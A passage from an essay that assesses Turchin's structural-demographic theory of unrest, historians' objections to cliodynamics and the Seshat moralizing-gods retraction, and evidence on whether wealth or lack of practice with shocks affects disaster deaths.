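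| Change in elite numbers | Change in relative elite income | Elite term multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Double | Halves | 4 |
| Double | Falls by a fifth | 2.5 |
| Double | Stays the same | 2 |
| Double | Doubles | 1 |

In the second row, for example, 2 divided by 0.8 is 2.5. In the last row, 2 divided by 2 is 1, so the term doesn't change. Whether the index shows rising stress therefore depends heavily on whether elites became poorer relative to everyone else as their numbers grew.

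### The forecast for 2010 to 2020

In 2010 Turchin forecast in a one-page letter to *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Ten years later, he and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database that counts political events in more than 200 countries. They looked at peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100.

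In the United States, both became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain, France, Italy and Spain had similar rises. The data stopped in 2018, so they don't include the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate.

Turchin deserves credit for the forecast. Unrest in these countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted more calm. He also published it in advance, which few theorists of history have done.

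But "growing instability" is a weak prediction. Turchin gave no figure for how much unrest would grow, so a much smaller rise would also have counted as a success. In 2010 unrest was close to its lowest level and had little room to fall further, so a forecaster who knew nothing about elites could have guessed the direction. One such success can't show that the reasoning behind the forecast was right.

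Turchin had a second reason to expect unrest. He believes that American violence also follows a cycle of about fifty years that peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and was due to peak again around 2020. Structural-demographic theory doesn't include this cycle. Since both ideas predicted rising unrest, we can't tell from the rise which of them, if either, was correct.

The timing of unrest in Europe is also hard for the model to explain. Turchin and Korotayev note that earlier peaks came at different times in different countries, but that the rises after 2010 were remarkably similar. If pressure builds separately in each country over decades, it would be a coincidence for five of them to reach the breaking point together. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain the timing more easily. In a later post, *In Paris*, Turchin judged that France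 was perhaps twenty years behind the United States because its relative wage started to fall later. Yet French unrest rose at the same time as American unrest. He could reply that unrest spreads between countries, and he and Korotayev do list foreign influences among the factors their index omits. But then the rise in French protests isn't evidence that French structural pressures were high.

Goldstone set out to explain revolutions and civil wars, but Turchin and Korotayev's test is about unrest much milder than the collapse of a state. They understandably left out revolutions and purges, which are too rare in western democracies to analyse. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated the previous peak in the 1960s. A country with many peaceful protests may be unhappy, or its citizens may just be confident that protest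 is safe and useful.

### What happened to American elites

The economist Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, tested three causal claims in Turchin's account of the United States: that a surplus of workers lowers relative wages, that lower wages produce more elites with falling incomes, and that these elites cause unrest. She found that American data supported none of them.

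On wages, she relied on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared about 500 groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as age, sex and education. Automation accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation in how the groups' wages changed between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for about 11 per cent. Workers who did routine tasks that machines could take over saw their wages fall the most relative to those of other workers.

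These percentages explain why some groups did better than others, but not directly why typical pay fell behind output. A surplus of workers that held down everyone's pay equally wouldn't create differences between groups. However, Georgescu also cites an estimate that automation explains about half of the fall in the share of American output that goes to workers, which is closer to what Turchin's relative wage measures. Together, these findings make it unlikely that a surplus of workers was the main reason typical pay fell behind output.

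Turchin's index could still work if Georgescu is right, because it uses the relative wage, not the supply of workers. If machines lower the relative wage, the index rises just as it would after immigration or a baby boom lowered it. Georgescu's finding changes the explanation, and therefore the remedy, more than the forecast. She recommends expanding education, whereas Turchin warned in 2010 against producing more graduates than the economy could absorb.

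Her second result is more damaging to Turchin's model, in which the relative income of American elites peaks around 1987 and then falls steeply. Georgescu found that the actual share of national income going to the richest fifth of households had risen steadily, as had the number of households earning over $150,000 after adjusting for inflation. This is close to the last row of the table above, in which elites become both richer and more numerous. When she put her figures into the index, it stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010.

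Her measures aren't ideal. A fifth of the population is a very broad elite, and the number of households above a fixed income will rise in any growing economy. Her other measure of elite numbers, law students per 10,000 Americans, was roughly flat until 2009 and then fell. That doesn't look like elite overproduction either, but law is only one profession. Above all, high average incomes among people who reached the elite don't show how many others tried and failed. Turchin could still be right that frustrated people cause unrest, but the steep rise in his index came from a calculation that contradicts the available income data.

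Georgescu also tested how well the rest of the index explains American demonstrations between 1946 and 2018. The relative wage, government debt, the share of people in their twenties and distrust of government together explained about 18 per cent of the variation. Yearly protest counts are noisy, so a theory about changes over decades may not need to fit them closely, but these four measures left most of the variation unexplained.

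### Who counts as an elite?

The political scientist Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, accuses Turchin of changing what "elite" means. Mounk says Turchin defines elites by income when he models the United States before the Civil War, but in later periods seems to mean people who hold rare positions, such as elected office. Francis Fukuyama made a similar complaint in a review of Turchin's 2023 book *End Times*, in which the elite is sometimes the top 1 per cent, sometimes the top 10 per cent and sometimes anyone with a degree.

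Mounk thinks the theory fails on either definition. If the elite means well-off graduates, the United States has no surplus of them. The median household income is $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5 per cent of recent graduates are unemployed, and graduates are no more likely than they were thirty years ago to have a job that doesn't need a degree. He contrasts this with South Korea in 1960, where law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and accepts that a gap of that size can destabilise a country.

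Mounk replies that if the elite means people in rare and prestigious positions, there have always been too many aspiring actors, novelists and professors. New history PhDs outnumbered academic jobs in the 1970s about as badly as they do now. This example helps him less than he thinks, because the 1970s followed the last great peak of American riots. His better point is that the voters who moved to Donald Trump in the recent upheaval were mostly working-class, and few of them had ever hoped to become professors.

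Turchin defines elites more carefully than this criticism suggests. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, a summary on his website, separates established elites from newcomers, from aspirants who want to join them, and from "counter-elites", aspirants who became radical after they failed. A well-paid lawyer who lost three elections could belong to the last group. Turchin also argues that competition raises the income people think they need to keep their status, so elites may feel financial pressure even as they get richer. Both ideas are plausible, and both would apply in a very rich society, where goods would be plentiful but high political offices would still be scarce.

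The index doesn't measure either of them. To test the idea, researchers would need to decide in advance which positions matter, count the people seeking each kind, and see whether unrest rises when the odds of getting one get worse.

### Chile, Poland and France

Growing abundance did not prevent unrest in Chile. Income per person doubled over about 25 years and the poverty rate fell from 38.6 per cent to around 8 per cent, but in October 2019 student protests set off riots across the country, with 3,300 protest actions in three months. Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024) calculated the index for Chile from 1938 to 2019 in *Squeezed from the top*. They found that it rose before all three of the country's main periods of conflict: the years around the 1973 coup, the protests against the Pinochet dictatorship in the 1980s, and the 2010s.

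They also estimated each term's weight from the data. Doubling the fiscal term raised predicted unrest by about 45 per cent, and doubling the popular term raised it by about 28 per cent. Doubling the elite term raised it by only 5 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A version of the index without the elite term fitted almost as well and did slightly better on a standard score that penalises unnecessary terms.

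Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues nevertheless call elite overproduction one of the main drivers of Chilean instability. They argue that elite tension rose before 1973 and 2019, which led to a new regime or an opening for reform, but not before the protests of the 1980s, which in their view changed no institutions. This argument rests on three episodes, and their own statistics support hardship and weak state finances as drivers instead.

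Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, found that Turchin's version of the index rose steeply between 1970 and 1990, which fits the fall of communism well. But the same calculation implied that 93 per cent of Poles belonged to the elite in the 1990s, and the equation allows the elite share to exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero.

The result also depends on μ₀, which controls how fast people join the elite. Turchin's 2013 paper used both 0.1 and 0.002 for μ₀, with little explanation. Suppose the elite starts at 10 per cent of the population, w₀ is 1, and the relative wage stays at 0.8. After 36 years, the elite includes everyone if μ₀ is 0.1, but less than 12 per cent of the population if μ₀ is 0.002.

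Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the term may reflect resentment that builds while wages stay low. This would explain why it rose in communist Poland, where workers had little hope of joining any elite. It would also turn a theory about surplus elites into one about popular discontent. For recent decades they could use actual data on managers, doctors, lawyers and similar professions. With these data, the index declined slightly after 2010, although political polarisation was increasing. They think emigration may have helped keep Poland calm, since many young people left after the country joined the European Union in 2004.

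In *Beyond circumstances*, Salerno, Vidal and Andrieu built a similar index for France from 1950 to 2023. They interpret recent unrest there as the cumulative result of long-term social changes rather than a string of separate incidents. That may well be true, but showing that an index can describe a country's past is easier than showing that it explains the unrest better than other theories do.

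### Two tests in 35 works

This weakness is common in the research. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) reviewed work in cliodynamics, Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history, and found 35 works mainly about structural-demographic theory. Sixteen applied the theory to particular cases, and only two were meant to test it: Georgescu's paper, and Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of Turchin's forecast. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would count as a bad one. These counts depend on how the reviewers classified each work. For example, they classified the Polish study as an application even though it found serious faults in the model.

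Neither Turchin nor Goldstone seems to have published a direct reply to Georgescu or Mounk. Goldstone has defended the theory against other critics, and Turchin generally answers that it needs more testing. In a 2023 guide for researchers, he and Daniel Hoyer wrote that the theory was "likely to fail in many ways" and that they hoped to learn from the errors. They proposed comparing its explanations of unrest with those of rival theories, a comparison that existing studies mostly lack.

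Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025) offer one such rival in *Using AI to model future societal instability*. They expect ageing to be the main strain in the coming decades, because governments will collect less tax and spend more on pensions and health care as the working-age share of the population shrinks. They predict a spending crisis in China, where that share may fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, and social tensions in the United States, Sweden and India. In Turchin's index, by contrast, fewer people in their twenties means less stress. Countries that are ageing quickly but have little competition for elite positions would therefore be good places to compare the two theories.

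For industrial societies, the evidence supports parts of Turchin's theory better than the whole. Unrest in Chile followed popular hardship and weak state finances, and Georgescu herself thinks that rising inequality may have contributed to recent American unrest. Nobody has yet shown that a surplus of elites adds much to either explanation. A fall in typical pay relative to output is a reasonable warning sign in a modern country, but forecasters can't yet use the index to predict how much unrest will occur, or in which decade.

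## What do historians object to, and how do modellers reply?

Many historians distrust any search for cycles in history. Their objections are strong against the claim that civilizations last a set number of years or fall for a single reason, but weaker against the more modest claim that certain pressures build up in states and make a breakdown more likely.

### Who decides what counts as one case?

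In 1948 the Dutch historian Pieter Geyl debated Arnold Toynbee on BBC radio. Toynbee had sorted most of recorded history into twenty-one civilizations, and he believed he had derived the pattern of their growth and breakdown from the facts. Geyl answered that Toynbee had chosen the units and examples that suited his theory.

When a civilization began to decline depends on what is counted as one civilization. Toynbee treated Greece and Rome as a single civilization and dated its breakdown to 431 BC, when Athens and Sparta went to war. Rome was then a small city-state, so by his account the Roman Empire rose while its civilization was declining. Glubb found three great powers in much the same centuries, each with its own rise and fall. We can't tell from the events alone which of them divided the past correctly.

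Toynbee replied that every historian has some general picture of the past, and that it is better to state it openly so that others can criticise it. That is true, but stating a pattern doesn't test it. Modellers have a better reply because they can choose which societies to study by a rule. Seshat, a databank of past societies, takes a set of regions around the world and records whichever polity held each one at a given time, so researchers can't leave out an empire within those regions because it doesn't fit their theory.

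### Chance, and the scale of the story

Small accidents can have enormous consequences, and no theory of empires can predict them. Mark Antony lost the battle of Actium in 31 BC, and with it his share of the Roman world. An old joke blames the defeat on the shape of Cleopatra's nose, because a less attractive queen wouldn't have distracted him.

Olivier Hekster, a historian of ancient Rome, thinks that coincidence and the scale at which historians observe events both limit the search for regularities, as Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos note in their review of the field. In 1242, for example, the Mongols withdrew from Hungary a few months after their ruler Ögedei died. A historian of that year has to ask whether his death saved central Europe, while someone comparing two thousand years of steppe empires would count it as one of hundreds of accidents.

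*Explaining large historical change* (2020) argues in response that an event can depend on accidents and still result from causal processes that researchers can study. Turchin goes further, arguing that populations can behave regularly even when individuals are unpredictable, just as the laws of thermodynamics arise from the chaotic motion of molecules. He adds that the limits of weather forecasts don't lead anyone to reject the physics of fluids.

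The comparison with molecules works for some parts of his theory and not for others. If *N* independent things vary at random, the random variation in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so the variation is around one part in a hundred billion. For a hundred states it is about one part in ten, and for a single state nothing averages out. People are also less independent than molecules, because a king can order others to march. Wages and birth rates may well follow regular patterns, since they depend on small decisions by millions of people, but the outbreak of a civil war may depend on just a few.

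A historical pattern can also be regular without being cyclical. Chinese emperors' reigns, for example, ended at a constant rate. Turchin's reply shows that laws of history are possible, but he needs other evidence to show that they are cyclical.

### Turning societies into numbers

To compare hundreds of societies, researchers have to reduce each one to a row of codes. The Egyptologist John Baines warns that this can obscure as much as it reveals when it removes local context. He has co-written papers that use the Seshat database, so he knows the method first-hand.

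*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) dates the first moralizing gods in its sample to Egypt around 2800 BC, because Egyptians believed that supernatural powers enforced *maat*, or order. The paper puts karma in Buddhism and the God of Christianity in the same category. This category doesn't show whether the beliefs affected behaviour in similar ways, which is a question for specialists in each religion.

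In *A Macroscope for Global History*, Seshat's builders Francois, Manning and colleagues reply that users can start from a pattern across thousands of years and then examine the history behind each coded data point. This is a good answer to Baines as long as the notes behind the codes are sound.

David Lempert, another critic, asks whether researchers can measure the key variables consistently. Modellers usually deal with this by combining many rough measures. An error in one matters little if the measures rise and fall together. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a single scale captured three-quarters of the variation in 51 measures of social complexity. Scheidel cites a later version with 536 polities, in which the figure is 79 per cent.

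This reply is convincing for the size and organisation of societies, but not for solidarity, frustrated ambition or the benefits of complexity, which are much harder to measure.

### The paper on moralizing gods

Ibn Khaldun thought religion could make a united group stronger. Some psychologists hold a related view, the Big Gods hypothesis. People who believe a god punishes cheating should be more willing to cooperate with strangers, so such beliefs may have helped small societies grow into large ones. If so, social complexity should increase faster after belief in these moralizing gods appears than before.

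Whitehouse and colleagues found the opposite. In the 12 regions with enough data, complexity rose more than five times as fast before moralizing gods appeared as it did afterwards. In ten of those regions, the gods appeared within a century of the society reaching a level of complexity corresponding to about a million people. The researchers concluded that moralizing gods appeared after societies had grown large, but might then have helped hold those societies together.

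In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the original paper's data and computer code and traced the problem to missing data. Of the 801 observations about moralizing gods, 490 (61 per cent) were marked as unknown or suspected unknown. The code had changed all 490 to "absent", which the original paper didn't mention.

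Most of the unknowns came from smaller societies, often ones without writing, so a belief seemed to begin when somebody first wrote it down. In Hawaii, moralizing gods appear in the data only when Europeans arrive, although later studies of Polynesian religion suggest that Hawaiians already believed in them. Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this problem and pointed out that writing appeared before moralizing gods in nine of the 12 regions, by 400 years on average. But much early writing was accounts and lists, which would seldom mention what the gods punished. Only one region, in northern China, was known to have lacked moralizing gods before they were first known to be present.

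When Beheim and colleagues repeated the analysis without the unknown cases, and also with standard methods for filling gaps, the threshold of a million people disappeared. Based on their models, moralizing gods probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before the first record of them. Moving each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data, reversed the original result.

This didn't prove that the gods came first, and the safest conclusion is that these data couldn't show whether they or complex societies did. Nearly all the "absent" cases had really been unknowns. Without them, the data contained hardly any societies known to lack moralizing gods, so no analysis could have found a threshold. The reversal was also fragile. In six of the regions, the first recorded gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries. When Beheim and colleagues left those regions out, complexity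 rose at about the same rate before and after the gods appeared, and they got a reversal only by moving the gods' first appearance back three centuries. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, by a co-author of the original paper, objected that Beheim and colleagues had mishandled gods that spread from societies that were already complex.

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. In their notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reprinted, they accepted that they should have labelled many cases as absent or "inferred absent" in the database, instead of converting the unknowns during the analysis. They maintained that their revised work still supported the conclusion. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about missing data.

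The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports much the same main findings. In *Big Gods and big science*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) explain that warfare and productive farming seem to have driven both social complexity and moralizing religion. They also published more than 400 pages explaining their coding decisions. They coded the answer for the Mande people of the Inland Niger Delta as unknown because there was too little evidence.

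Some critics still think the database treats too many gaps in the evidence as absences. In the entry for the Paris region, for example, Seshat's experts infer that morality wasn't the main concern of religion as far back as the Bell Beaker period, more than four thousand years ago, because it wasn't the main concern of any known polytheistic religion in pre-Christian Europe. They may be right, but people of that period left no texts to confirm it.

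### How far to trust Seshat

Other historians doubted much more of the religious data. In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues compared Seshat's codes for 12 Chinese polities with entries that specialists had written or checked, and found that fewer than a third of the codes matched. For one Chinese region, 110 data points on religion and ritual rested on 16 separate observations. Research assistants had copied the rest from one polity to the next, so a single observation about ritual under the Shang dynasty was reused for the Ming, more than 2,500 years later. The paper by Whitehouse et al. had said that experts were involved at every step, but the project's website named no expert reviewer for 63 per cent of the polities.

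Whitehouse's team replied that the website's records of expert review had been inaccurate, and added more names. *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* attributes the wider criticisms to misunderstandings or misrepresentations of the team's methods.

Slingerland and several of Beheim's co-authors work on a rival to Seshat, the Database of Religious History, so they have a reason to find fault, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. Their own database shows that asking specialists doesn't always settle a question. Three experts contributed entries on the late Shang. The one Seshat had relied on thought it had no moralizing god, and the other two disagreed.

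The affair is a good reason to distrust Seshat's data on the beliefs of people without writing. It is weaker evidence against the data on territory, population or the dates of states, because ruins and neighbours' records provide more evidence about those. Short-lived states may still be missing from these data. About 30 per cent of the 127 works that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed engage with Seshat, so an error in it can spread widely.

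Seshat's openness also deserves some credit. Beheim and colleagues could find the problem within weeks because Whitehouse's team had published its data and code. When a historian misjudges the evidence in a narrative book, the error is much harder to find.

### Did most people live through it?

*Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by the archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, was largely a response to Jared Diamond's bestseller. It argues that societies rarely fail outright, and that people usually adapt and reorganise. Chichén Itzá, a Maya city in the northern Yucatán peninsula, flourished while many cities farther south were emptying, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Middleton likewise distinguishes the end of a state from the end of its people and culture.

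Tainter can accept all of this, because he defines collapse as a loss of complexity. A people can keep its language and gods while losing its cities, officials and long-distance trade. Such losses could also be very hard on ordinary people. After Roman rule ended in Britain, people stopped using coins and the potter's wheel for generations. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that even the cattle of the former western provinces became smaller. "Reorganisation" is too mild a word for these losses or for the emptying of the southern Maya lowlands.

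Hoyer (2023), in *Decline and Fall, Growth and Spread, or Resilience?*, finds no clear consensus on how best to study these changes. The consequences of crises don't reliably occur together, so the date a state fell is a poor guide to what its people suffered. A sensible start is to record separately what happened to government, population, living standards and culture.

### The 2026 debate

Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) is about why almost everyone now lives in a large society organised as a state. It covers growth more than decline but uses the same methods. In 2026 the journal *Cliodynamics* published several essays on it. Critics from archaeology, economics and research on state origins questioned whether patterns across many polities can support Turchin's conclusions about causes.

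In *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, Nikolay Kradin (2026) compared those conclusions with other databases, including one on chiefdoms at the University of Pittsburgh. This is more useful than another analysis of Seshat, because different teams are less likely to make the same coding mistakes. However, Kradin and the archaeologist Gary Feinman, another of the critics, had both co-written Seshat papers with Turchin.

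Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, wrote about how little contact historians and modellers have, and didn't assess the book's argument. Among the 20 most recent works to cite *Secular Cycles*, he found no works of conventional history. As editor of a journal of ancient history, he had once invited a survey article to introduce his colleagues to this research. It has received 16 citations, nine of them from its own authors, Turchin, Whitehouse's group or the journal *Cliodynamics*.

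Scheidel thinks both sides lose by this. Historians lack a wider framework for their detailed studies, and modellers miss the chance to influence the people who teach history. Modellers also need help with causes that work over years instead of centuries, and with cases that don't fit their theories. In Turchin's theory, for example, cavalry plays a large part in the growth of empires, but the Incas built a huge empire without horses, and Scheidel doubts that their use of llamas explains it. Scheidel hopes that AI will make it easier for historians without statistical training to take part.

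The dispute over moralizing gods supports his argument, since closer work with specialists might have exposed the weak codes before publication. But his citation counts can't show why historians stay away from the research. Some have never come across it, and others may know it but find that it doesn't help with the questions they study.

### Which cycles survive

Historians' objections are strongest against theories about the life course of whole civilizations, such as Spengler's and Toynbee's. Historians can't agree on where a civilization begins, and its people and customs usually outlast its governments, so there is no single thing that is born, ages and dies, and better data wouldn't change that.

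States are different, because historians can usually date a government's beginning and end at least roughly. But states still don't follow a timetable, because one death or battle can bring a breakdown forward by decades or delay it. That would be enough to refute Glubb's 250-year figure even if his dates were sound, though empty treasuries and falling wages could still make a state easier to overthrow.

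Baines's concern about context applies mainly to explanations that rely on a single cause. In Ibn Khaldun's account, outside recruits revived the Almohads but sidelined the later Abbasid caliphs. The two cases would look the same in a database that recorded only whether a dynasty used outside troops. Lempert's objection means that Ibn Khaldun's theory, which depends on solidarity, remains largely untested, but the objection doesn't refute any of the theories.

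## Do rich or sheltered societies cope worse with shocks?

Rich societies lose fewer lives than poor ones in most kinds of disaster, which is strong evidence against the claim that wealth by itself weakens a society's ability to adapt. The idea that societies cope badly with shocks they haven't had practice with is more plausible, but the largest study of it has a serious flaw.

The effects of wealth are easy to confuse with the effects of being sheltered from shocks. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti and, by most estimates, killed more than 100,000 people. The next month an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed around 525 people. Chile was much richer, so it could afford stronger buildings. It also had far more experience, because large earthquakes are common there, and its building codes account for them. The Haitian earthquake was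 closer to a big city, but even without that difference, the comparison wouldn't show how much of Chile's advantage came from money and how much from experience.

Wealth could also harm people indirectly by sheltering them from small shocks. For example, a flood wall keeps out small floods, so families build houses behind it and forget how to evacuate. When a larger flood comes over the wall, they may be worse off than neighbours who are flooded every few years. In that case, the harm comes from lack of practice, and a rich society could reduce that harm with drills and building rules without becoming poorer.

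### Did prehistoric populations learn from bad times?

In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues examined whether practice with shocks helped populations cope in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. There are no prehistoric censuses, so the researchers estimated changes in population from radiocarbon dates. Laboratories can date a charred seed or a bone by the radioactive carbon left in it. More people generally leave more hearths and rubbish, so a century with many dated remains probably had more people than a century with few. The study used over 40,000 dates, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Frequent Disturbances Increased the Resilience of Past Populations* (2024).

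For each region, Riris and colleagues added the dates into a curve and compared it with a model of steady growth. They counted a downturn wherever the curve fell clearly below the model for more than ten years, and found 154. They then measured how far each population fell and how fully it recovered:

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Here *b* is the height of the curve when the downturn began, *x* is its lowest point and *e* is its height when the downturn ended. If a population fell from 100 to 60 and then recovered to 90, its resistance would be 0.43 and its resilience 0.6. A resistance of 1 means the population didn't fall, and a resilience of 1 means it recovered fully. Riris and colleagues call resilience a rate of recovery, but the formula doesn't include time, so it measures how complete a recovery was, not how fast.

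Populations with more frequent downturns fell less and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than several other groups, and Riris and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure made them better at surviving. Survivors may have learned which foods and places to rely on in bad years, for example, or built ties with more distant communities. In *Towards an antifragility framework in past human–environment dynamics*, Jaffe, Caramanica and Price similarly argue that stress can strengthen a society.

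The way Riris and colleagues measured frequency makes this result much weaker. They divided each downturn's position in its region's sequence (first, second and so on) by that downturn's length. Suppose two regions each have a fifth downturn, which lasts 50 years in one and 500 years in the other. The frequency is 5/50, or 100 per thousand years, in the first region and only 10 per thousand years in the second. The first population appears to have ten times as much experience, though both have been through four earlier downturns. A short decline also has less time to become deep, so this measure could link high frequency to high resistance even if nobody had learned anything. Counting the downturns in a fixed period before each one would have been a better test.

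The data have other problems. Riris and colleagues left out regions where earlier researchers had found no downturns, and these may have been the most resilient. There is no clear evidence of what caused 65 of the 154 downturns. Radiocarbon dates are often uncertain by decades, which can make a sudden crash look like a gradual decline, and the number of dates also depends on where archaeologists have dug and what the soil has preserved. Even a real recovery in population might have come from newcomers moving into empty land, and had little to do with what survivors had learned.

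Evidence from recent floods is mixed. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (Vesco, von Uexkull and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,225 floods between 2000 and 2018. Floods tended to kill more people in countries that had experienced many others in the previous decade. This is some evidence against the idea that experience with floods helps countries cope, but large countries have more floods simply because of their size, and people in one province may learn nothing from floods in another.

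Bangladesh is a better example of learning. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, and another killed about 138,000 in 1991. The government and the Red Crescent built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to spread warnings. Cyclone Sidr, also a very powerful storm, killed about 3,400 in 2007. Bangladesh was still poor, so it learned from disaster without great wealth, though it needed organisations that could act on what people had learned.

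### Which ancient societies held together?

Disaster planners usually recommend giving local people a say in decisions, while some psychologists expect societies with strict, well-enforced norms to cope better. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine tested both ideas in *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018) by comparing 33 societies before and after 22 climate disasters. He found that societies with wider political participation were more resilient.

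He later studied 20 societies in the northern hemisphere that lived through the cold decades after a series of volcanic eruptions began in 536. He scored each one on participation, meaning how far its leaders shared authority and let people deal with outsiders, and on how much its population, health, conflict, settlements and rituals changed. Societies with more participation changed less. The correlation was 0.47, so participation accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation.

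This result rests on only 20 cases, so a few different judgements about the archaeology could change it. Peregrine also treats a society as resilient if it changed little, so one that reorganised itself successfully would score badly. He adjusted the later test for the number of levels of government but not for wealth. His work therefore suggests that sharing power helps, but it doesn't show whether rich societies are better or worse at sharing it.

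### Do richer countries lose more people?

The economist Matthew Kahn (2005) compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012), which summarises this research, also lists low inequality and low corruption as advantages. Most rich countries have several of these advantages, so it is hard to attribute their lower death tolls to any one of them.

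Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, used a reinsurance company's records of more than 16,000 events between 1980 and 2016. They divided deaths by the number of people living near each event, and economic losses by the value of the output produced there. Between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, the death rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level and the loss rate to about a fifth. The death rate in poorer countries was still 4.4 times that in richer ones, and about nine times for coastal floods and windstorms.

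Deaths fell steeply with income among poor countries and more slowly among rich ones. However, Formetta and Feyen fitted a curve that can't turn upwards, so it is a poor test of whether deaths rise again at very high incomes. They also didn't adjust for inequality, government, or the strength of each storm or flood.

In *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026) studied 7,061 disasters between 1990 and 2020 and scored the affected regions, not just the countries, on an index of health, education and income. When a storm struck, people in the least developed regions were about eight times as likely to die as people in the most developed, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23. For floods, they were three times as likely. Developed regions still had an advantage when the researchers compared floods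 and storms of similar strength.

Their data probably understate this advantage, because disaster databases record an event only if it does enough harm. A moderate storm that a rich city gets through without trouble doesn't appear in the comparison. Teber and colleagues found that the weather usually had to be more extreme to cause a recorded disaster in a developed region.

The pattern is less consistent among the most developed regions. People in the second most developed group of regions were less than half as likely to die in a storm as people in the most developed group. Heat waves are a larger exception, with a death risk nine times as high in the most developed regions as in the least developed. Old people are especially likely to die of heat, and rich regions have more of them. Part of the difference is probably due to record-keeping, since poor countries record few heat deaths. Still,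 people live longer partly because of wealth, and an older population is more vulnerable to heat. This vulnerability is different from softness or lost solidarity, and air conditioning can reduce it.

Teber and colleagues also found that, among less developed regions, the risk was higher in those that lagged behind the rest of their country. They conclude that inequality makes disasters worse. That may be right, but a lagging region may also have a weak local government or sit on a dangerous coast, and their index measures neither.

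### Money and government

Vesco and colleagues tried to separate the effect of politics on flood deaths from that of income. They adjusted for each flood's severity and duration, the number of people in its path, the terrain, the country's output per person and the development of the flooded area. They added six political measures, one at a time. Floods killed fewer people in countries with accountable and effective governments, and many more in countries with recent armed conflict. Including conflict improved predictions of deaths more than including any other political measure.

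Giving every country in the model New Zealand's politics, but leaving its income and weather unchanged, lowered the average predicted deaths per flood between 2015 and 2018 from 93 to 48. This doesn't prove that better government would save that many lives, since peaceful and well-run countries may have other advantages that the model doesn't include.

In the main model used by Vesco and colleagues, countries with higher output per person had more flood deaths. This is weak evidence that wealth makes floods deadlier, because output per person and local development were so closely correlated that the model couldn't separate their effects well. When they removed local development from the model, higher output per person was associated with fewer deaths, as in other studies.

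National income alone doesn't protect a country from disasters. Libya earns large sums from oil, but in September 2023, after years of civil war, two neglected dams burst above the city of Derna, and the flood may have killed more than 10,000 people. A single disaster under a bad government can also greatly affect global death tolls. Storms killed 36,652 people worldwide between 2015 and 2025, compared with 184,237 in the previous decade, according to The Standard's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up*. About 138,000 of the earlier deaths came from Cyclone Nargis in 2008, when Myanmar's military rulers obstructed foreign aid.

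Some protection is fairly cheap. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) compares deaths from floods and storms in 2000–09 and 2014–23. The death rate fell by 73 per cent in countries that had health early warning systems and by 21 per cent in those that didn't. Countries that set up such systems were probably improving in other ways too. Cael, who analysed trends in the largest public disaster database, also credits better adaptation for making floods and storms in Asia less deadly.

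### COVID-19 as a test of a new problem

A rich society could be good at surviving familiar dangers such as storms and floods and still be slow to notice a new one. COVID-19 tested this more directly, because every country faced the same unfamiliar disease within a few months.

Income protected countries less against COVID-19 than it does against storms. Up to April 2023, high-income countries reported more infections per person, while infected people were more likely to die in low-income countries, according to *Global trends in COVID-19 incidence and case fatality rates (2019–2023)*. The virus reached many rich countries early because they have more international travel. They also have older populations and tested far more people. A country that tests only its sickest patients will seem to have fewer infections, and a higher death rate among infected people, than it really does.

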